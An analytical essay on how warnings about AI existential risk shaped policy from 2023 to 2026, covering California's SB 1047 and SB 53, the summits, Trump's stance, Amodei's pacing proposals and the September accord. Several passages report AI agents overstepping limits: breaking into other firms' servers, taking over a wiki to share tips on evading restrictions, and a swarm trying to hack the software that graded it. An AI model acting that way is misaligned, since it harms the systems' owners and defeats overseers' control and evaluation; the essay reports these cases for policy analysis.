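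*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) concludes that poorly supported speculation about existential risk harms efforts to regulate the damage AI does now. It reviews 81 papers on existential risk and AI, selected from 233 results in two scholarly databases. Many of them made bold claims with little support, using growth models that assume ever faster progress, for example, or describing machines that become conscious and then rebel. Few considered who owns the infrastructure that AI runs on or how companies use their power. The review recommends studying how AI is embedded in society instead of the worst thing it might do.

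Bareis and colleagues argue that the narrative was shaping policy, citing von der Leyen's speech, a Californian bill on catastrophic harms, and Bengio's appointment to help lead work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These examples show that the subject had reached politics, but not that officials neglected anything else as a result, which a review of academic papers could not establish. Bareis and colleagues also name the investor Marc Andreessen among the people whose political ties moved existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of the existential risk narrative, and *The Stories We Govern By* uses one of his texts to represent the accelerationists.

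A related complaint is that governments reacted more strongly than the evidence justified. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises the argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, which is one of the two main reasons for expecting a catastrophe. It cites Sunak's summit as an example of policy interest that calls for a correspondingly strong argument. That demand is fair, but governments also prepare for pandemics and wars without proof that they will happen, and testing a model costs much less than banning it.

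The fullest reply to the claim of distraction is by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They restate it as a formal argument with two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation.
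- It helps companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet.

The second premise is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Technology executives are prominent in AI policy because they are rich and powerful, just as tobacco and energy executives were prominent while denying that their products were dangerous. Frightening the public is also a risky way to avoid regulation. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to American financial regulators that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements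 to stop employees from reporting safety risks, which would be strange if the company wanted everyone to talk about danger.

The extinction warnings do not seem to have drawn attention away from AI's immediate harms. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed the one on catastrophic harms. Searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it held steady or grew while extinction was in the news. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not make readers worry less about immediate harms.

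Swoboda and colleagues concede that extinction warnings may distract somewhat from present harms. A regulator might have to choose, for example, between requiring companies to clean biased training data and requiring tests for dangerous abilities. Risto Uuk, one of the main authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group is hardly neutral. Steady funding also doesn't show how much faster work on present harms might have grown if ministers had talked only about those harms.

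The case that extinction warnings crowded out attention to AI's present harms is strongest in Britain, where the summit lasted two days, the prime minister had one major speech on AI to give, and the institute had a limited number of testers. But the government had already decided against a new AI law in a policy paper in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. Even without that statement, Sunak's government was not going to introduce an AI act to help people denied a job or a loan because of biased software.

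## What did the backlash since 2024 do to government action?

Opposition to warnings about AI became much better organised in 2024, when California legislators responded to the warnings with a bill that would have imposed duties on companies. AI developers and their investors lobbied hard against the bill, and the governor vetoed it. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

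Governments kept acting on AI after the backlash began, but they mostly chose measures that placed little burden on companies. Even Trump, who called fears about AI "a hoax" on 14 September 2026, signed a safety accord with six AI companies 15 days later.

### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. One of its sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement the year before. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House of Representatives.

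California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
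| Catastrophe | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Before release | Assess the model, and withhold it if the risk of such harm is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Be able to switch the model off completely | No duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No duty |
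| Reports of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 per cent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

Wiener framed the risk in SB 53 much as he had in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Neither bill mentions extinction, and both define a catastrophe by deaths and damages, which a prosecutor can count. SB 53 also lists a model evading its developer's control as a possible cause of catastrophe, so it addresses that risk at least as openly as SB 1047 did.

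Newsom's stated reasons do not fully explain why he changed his mind. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 also singles out the largest models, using the same computing threshold.

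The duties changed far more. SB 1047 would have let a state official sue a company for releasing a model without taking reasonable care. This alarmed developers such as Meta that let anyone download their models and cannot recall them. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and follow them. Sixteen companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such plans, so the law added little to their costs.

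The politics had also improved for Wiener. After the veto, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent critic of SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow its report, which made the bill awkward for Newsom to reject. Republicans in Congress had tried to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, but the US Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the other companies opposed it less strongly than they had opposed SB 1047.

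The smaller duties and the experts' approval therefore explain Newsom's signature better than any change in framing. But the weaker law has a gap that matters for the events of 2026. A company must report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but if its model breaks into another firm's servers without hurting anyone, the company may not have to report the break-in unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

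### Safety loses its place in the title

The governments that had met at Bletchley Park for an "AI Safety Summit" held an "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told them he had come to talk about opportunity and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The French hosts also wanted to talk about growth, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI. Trump's election cannot explain the whole change, because the organisers had chosen the summit's name and agenda while Biden was still in office.

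About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government thought the declaration had too little on national security, which was almost the opposite of Vance's complaint.

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would stop working on bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its staff kept studying loss of control of AI. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but the center kept testing models for cyber and biological dangers.

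Both governments dropped the word "safety" but kept much of the work on catastrophic misuse. The European Commission also left its rules on catastrophic risk in place. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, but the duties for models with systemic risk had taken effect on schedule that August. The backlash was at least as bad for people concerned about biased software as for people concerned about extinction.

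India called the next meeting, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the "AI Impact Summit". It organised the agenda around people, planet and progress. One of the seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and others dealt with skills, science, economic development and access to computing power. Those subjects suited India because it wanted to speak for developing countries, where many governments worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

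### Who caused the backlash?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that a backlash had been inevitable, and he put some of the blame on people who shared his concern about AI risk. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they had used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

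That may be true of public debate, but it does not fit the political record very well. In 2024 the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", a complaint about regulation and bias rather than talk of extinction. In California, companies objected mainly to legal liability. By August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors had committed more than $100 million to a political group that opposed strict AI laws. They would have had a motive to oppose those laws even if the risk had been described more mildly.

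Some campaigners did adapt their language. In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) advised the Trump administration to require an off-switch on all advanced AI systems. It also recommended action against technology monopolies, AI "free from ideological agendas" and close contact with the White House Faith Office. Trump's AI Action Plan that July included tests for national security risks and research on how AI systems work, but did not require an off-switch. As in California, the softer request did better, this time with a government that the institute had tried to address in its own terms.

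### A voluntary review and a sudden ban

In early June 2026 Trump signed an order under which companies could voluntarily submit new models to the government before release. The order also created a clearing house for cybersecurity information and required federal agencies to improve their defences. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that he signed it without a public ceremony and describes it as coming full circle in 17 months, although Biden had required developers to report.

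The same week, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law, and a House Republican and a House Democrat circulated their own draft. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI wanted Congress to turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. The company had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

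The administration could move quickly when it wanted to. That month it banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because officials feared users could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the White House had to use export control law because the United States had no law on AI safety.

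This was the toughest action any American government had taken against an AI model, and it came from an administration that wanted as little regulation as possible. Officials who ridiculed the idea of AI taking over the world evidently took hacking seriously. But they had published no standard that Anthropic could have met in advance, and nothing obliged them to treat the next company the same way. A law with clear tests would have been more predictable for the industry than this improvised ban.

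### The summer's break-ins

The incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere followed in July and August. Researchers later found that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier case in which its agents took over a German programming wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the wiki as a message board for tips on evading restrictions, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

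Employees of AI companies grew more outspoken. In July, 1,134 of them signed a letter asking the government to build the means to control the pace of development. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

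On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which he thought could outrun people's ability to control it. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

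He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons could come first.

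Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and promised that the evaluators could publish their findings without its editorial control. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and Amodei also wanted a waiver from American competition law (Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis and Musk backed the idea of slowing down, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that he agreed.

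Amodei wanted training to continue at a pace that left time for safety work, a milder proposal than the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. His argument followed much of the advice researchers had drawn from earlier warnings, since he began with cures for disease, described a specific and recent event, and offered a remedy.

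Amodei gave a date for his forecast, so he could lose credibility, as Carl Sagan did over his Kuwait forecast, even if companies avoid the danger by taking his advice.

### Trump calls it a hoax

Trump dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). The essay's wording therefore did not provoke his hostility. On 13 September, Trump accepted that guardrails were possible but complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He gave no details of any rules he might accept, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

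Trump's main argument was the race with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said. The next day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that the fears were a hoax and that robots would not take over the world. Huang, whose company sells chips to nearly all the leading AI developers, had also called the risks overblown.

Amodei had himself cited the AI race with China at Davos that January to argue against selling it chips. In September he tried to combine the race argument with caution, saying that a coordinated slowdown need not cost the United States its lead. Trump could accept the race argument without the case for a slowdown, because a president who believes that winning in AI decides everything will see any delay as a concession, even when three of the companies in the race ask for it.

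### The claim, the motives and the movement

With the word "hoax," Trump attacked the claim that AI could become dangerous. Only refuting that claim would settle the matter, and he offered very little evidence against it. He had a reasonable point about extinction, which nobody can demonstrate in advance. But OpenAI's agents had broken into other people's servers, and his own officials had banned two models over a related danger three months earlier.

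David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, attacked Amodei's motives. He said the proposal looked like "regulatory capture", in which an established company seeks rules that newer rivals would struggle to meet. He also pointed out that AI companies could face enormous claims for damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He added that if the unreleased models were so frightening, the companies could slow down without anyone's permission.

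Trump had asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. This contradicts Sacks's claim that regulation would protect Anthropic from competitors, since rules that drove the company out of business could not also protect it. Sacks's point about damages is also hard to reconcile with the hoax theory, because a company has no reason to fear being sued over a cyberattack that its models could not carry out.

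Critics with no loyalty to Trump had similar suspicions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's claim that developers could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" gives this argument some support, because the leading company has the most advantage to keep. The older argument that AI companies use existential risk as a business strategy fits this case better than most.

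Anthropic's agreement to let outside evaluators publish what they find is some evidence of its sincerity, because the findings may embarrass the company just as it is courting investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which the company warned those investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weaker evidence, since companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

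The request for a waiver from competition law caused the most practical trouble. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. The lawsuit gave company lawyers a reason to discourage public promises about pace, whatever its merits.

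Other opponents attacked the people Amodei knew. In late September a memo about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and has long funded research on AI risk, circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that a political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it. The adviser claimed the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "shrimp over families". The adviser also named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network. Both have said they do not belong to the movement.

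Effective altruism and AI safety are connected, and officials have good reason to ask who funds their advisers. But the memo also brought up abortion, veganism and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried without tying any of them to Amodei. Its argument also didn't account for the same request from Musk and Altman, neither of whom is seen as a follower of the movement. Opponents of SB 1047 had used a similar tactic in 2024, accusing Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety of standing to profit from the bill through a start-up that tested AI systems. Hendrycks gave up his shares, but the governor still vetoed the bill.

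A second document against Amodei, of unknown origin, accused him of "deep Democratic ties" and of distrusting Trump in a dispute with the Pentagon. *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he dined with the president on 27 September, their first meeting alone. White House officials had advised against it months before, because one of them considered Amodei "a little too weird" for Trump. The attacks on Amodei's character did not prevent the meeting, though Trump said a few hours before dinner that he was for "Let's go and let's win".

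### The accord of 29 September

Two days later Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what the companies agreed to put in place:

- controls that monitor a model during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking other systems
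- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- a committee of independent board members that oversees the work and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

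At first the accord had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team to monitor safety |
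| 31 December 2026 | An external auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | A published timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | A meeting of the independent board committee, as an aim |

A company can meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The promises remain voluntary, so the government has no penalty for a company that misses a date. Even so, the deadlines make the accord easier to check than most official statements about AI, because journalists can ask each company in January to name its auditor.

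### Incidents, elections or warnings?

The clearest sign of the summer's incidents is in the text of the accord, which promises that models will not hack other systems in unintended ways. That promise would have seemed odd a year earlier, but by September three signatories had reported such cases. The administration had also shown in June that it would act on cyber risks. Congressional leaders, the public and the companies could all point to a recent event, and Engagious had found that an account of the Hugging Face break-in persuaded conservatives who were unmoved by experts' warnings.

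The warnings probably influenced the accord's promise of outside evaluation. Amodei had asked for outside evaluators on 12 September, and 17 days later the signatories promised to use an external auditor or evaluator. He has since written that the steps in the accord are similar to his own. But outside audits were already a familiar idea, which Californian legislators had put into SB 1047. The accord also left out the permanent access and the right to publish that made Amodei's version demanding. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord required, so for them the White House was endorsing part of an existing commitment.

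The midterm elections of 3 November help to explain the hurry. Garekar reported in mid-September that politicians were under growing pressure to act as the public turned against AI and data centres. A signing ceremony with famous executives let Trump show voters that he had done something, without a law that would anger his supporters in the industry. But the election may not have been the only reason, because the administration set the accord's deadlines a month after the vote, when it could have forgotten the accord. A wish to forestall a stricter law in the next Congress could explain both the hurry and the later deadlines.

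In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary promises to Biden after public warnings, without any break-ins by AI agents. Warnings can therefore be enough to produce a voluntary agreement with a sympathetic president. Trump was hostile, and he had responded to two weeks of appeals from the industry's most powerful executives only by repeating that they were wrong. The incidents are the best explanation for why his administration acted at all. Its long-standing dislike of regulation explains why it settled for promises.

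This is a judgement about likelihood, because no participant has given a detailed account of the negotiations. Notes of the dinner on 27 September or an early draft of the accord could change it. For example, if a draft from August already contained the four layers of control, Amodei's essay would deserve much less credit.

### Why the name came without the slowdown

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that he had inaugurated "The Era of Super Intelligence". Campaigners had been using "super intelligence" for something they wanted to ban. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *AISN #83* that the term meant AI in the accord.

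Trump adopted "superintelligence", the most alarming word in the debate, and presented it as an American achievement to celebrate and speed up. In Entman's terms, he kept the label but replaced the problem, the judgement and the remedy. A slowdown would have contradicted this message and his argument about China. It would also have needed a waiver from competition law, which critics on the left opposed too, and a way to check that every company was keeping to the agreed pace.

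The new name could make it harder to campaign for a ban on superintelligence. If every chatbot counts as superintelligence, such a ban sounds like a ban on chatbots, and a worried voter may start to doubt the danger. There is no good evidence that Trump, who likes grand names, chose the word for this reason. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, so legislators can still write a narrow ban if they define their terms.

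Trump's position on China was also less firm than his speeches suggested. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that he had turned down such calls despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the White House with steps towards a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents. A hotline would not commit either country to slowing down, but it is a small part of the international cooperation Amodei had requested.

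In that November essay, Amodei asked for a law. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators inside each company, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and broader control over the pace of development. He considered a full pause neither possible nor desirable. He had welcomed a voluntary accord only about two months earlier, but his request for binding rules makes it harder to argue that he had wanted only a friendly arrangement with the government.

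### Stronger words elsewhere

Some American legislators wanted much more than Amodei did. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent systems, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. A critical article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), argued that this would cover existing products. Casar has since made it a priority for the next Congress to pass a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That is close to one of Amodei's speed limits, so the two could end up supporting the same clause even though they disagree about a pause.

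France took the lead in Europe. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside tests "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) notes that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Macron had put safety back in the title less than two years after hosting the AI Action Summit. The summer's incidents are a more likely reason for the change than any new argument, since the arguments were already available in 2025.

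Two weeks later, António Guterres appealed in Barbados for a global framework within a year. Campaigners can judge governments against that deadline, but the appeal doesn't oblige any government to negotiate.

In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest statement on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation.

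The essay weakens the claim that only Westerners worry about extinction and gives American officials a reason to test whether China would negotiate. It does not show that Chinese companies will slow down. The Soviet government also publicly embraced the theory of nuclear winter, but American analysts could not tell what its leaders believed.

On the four steps of policy uptake, the responses since 2025 look like this:

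| Response | Danger it stresses | Highest step |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Deaths and damage, including from loss of control | Binding rules |
| Trump's June order | Cyberattacks | New institution (a clearing house), with voluntary reviews |
| Ban on two Anthropic models | Weak cybersecurity safeguards | Binding, but for one company and about two weeks |
| White House accord | Hacking, biological and chemical threats | Official words, with a task force to follow them up |
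| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence | Official words, unless Congress passes it |
| Paris Call | Serious incidents | Official words |
| Guterres's appeal | AI risks in general | Official words |
| *Qiushi* essay | Human survival | Official words at most |

The two measures with legal force concern harms that officials could define narrowly, for example by a number of deaths or by a safeguard that users could bypass. The bill on superintelligence and the *Qiushi* essay use the strongest language but have not yet bound anyone, partly because they are recent. Newsom took a year to go from a veto to a signature, and the bill in Congress is only about three months old.
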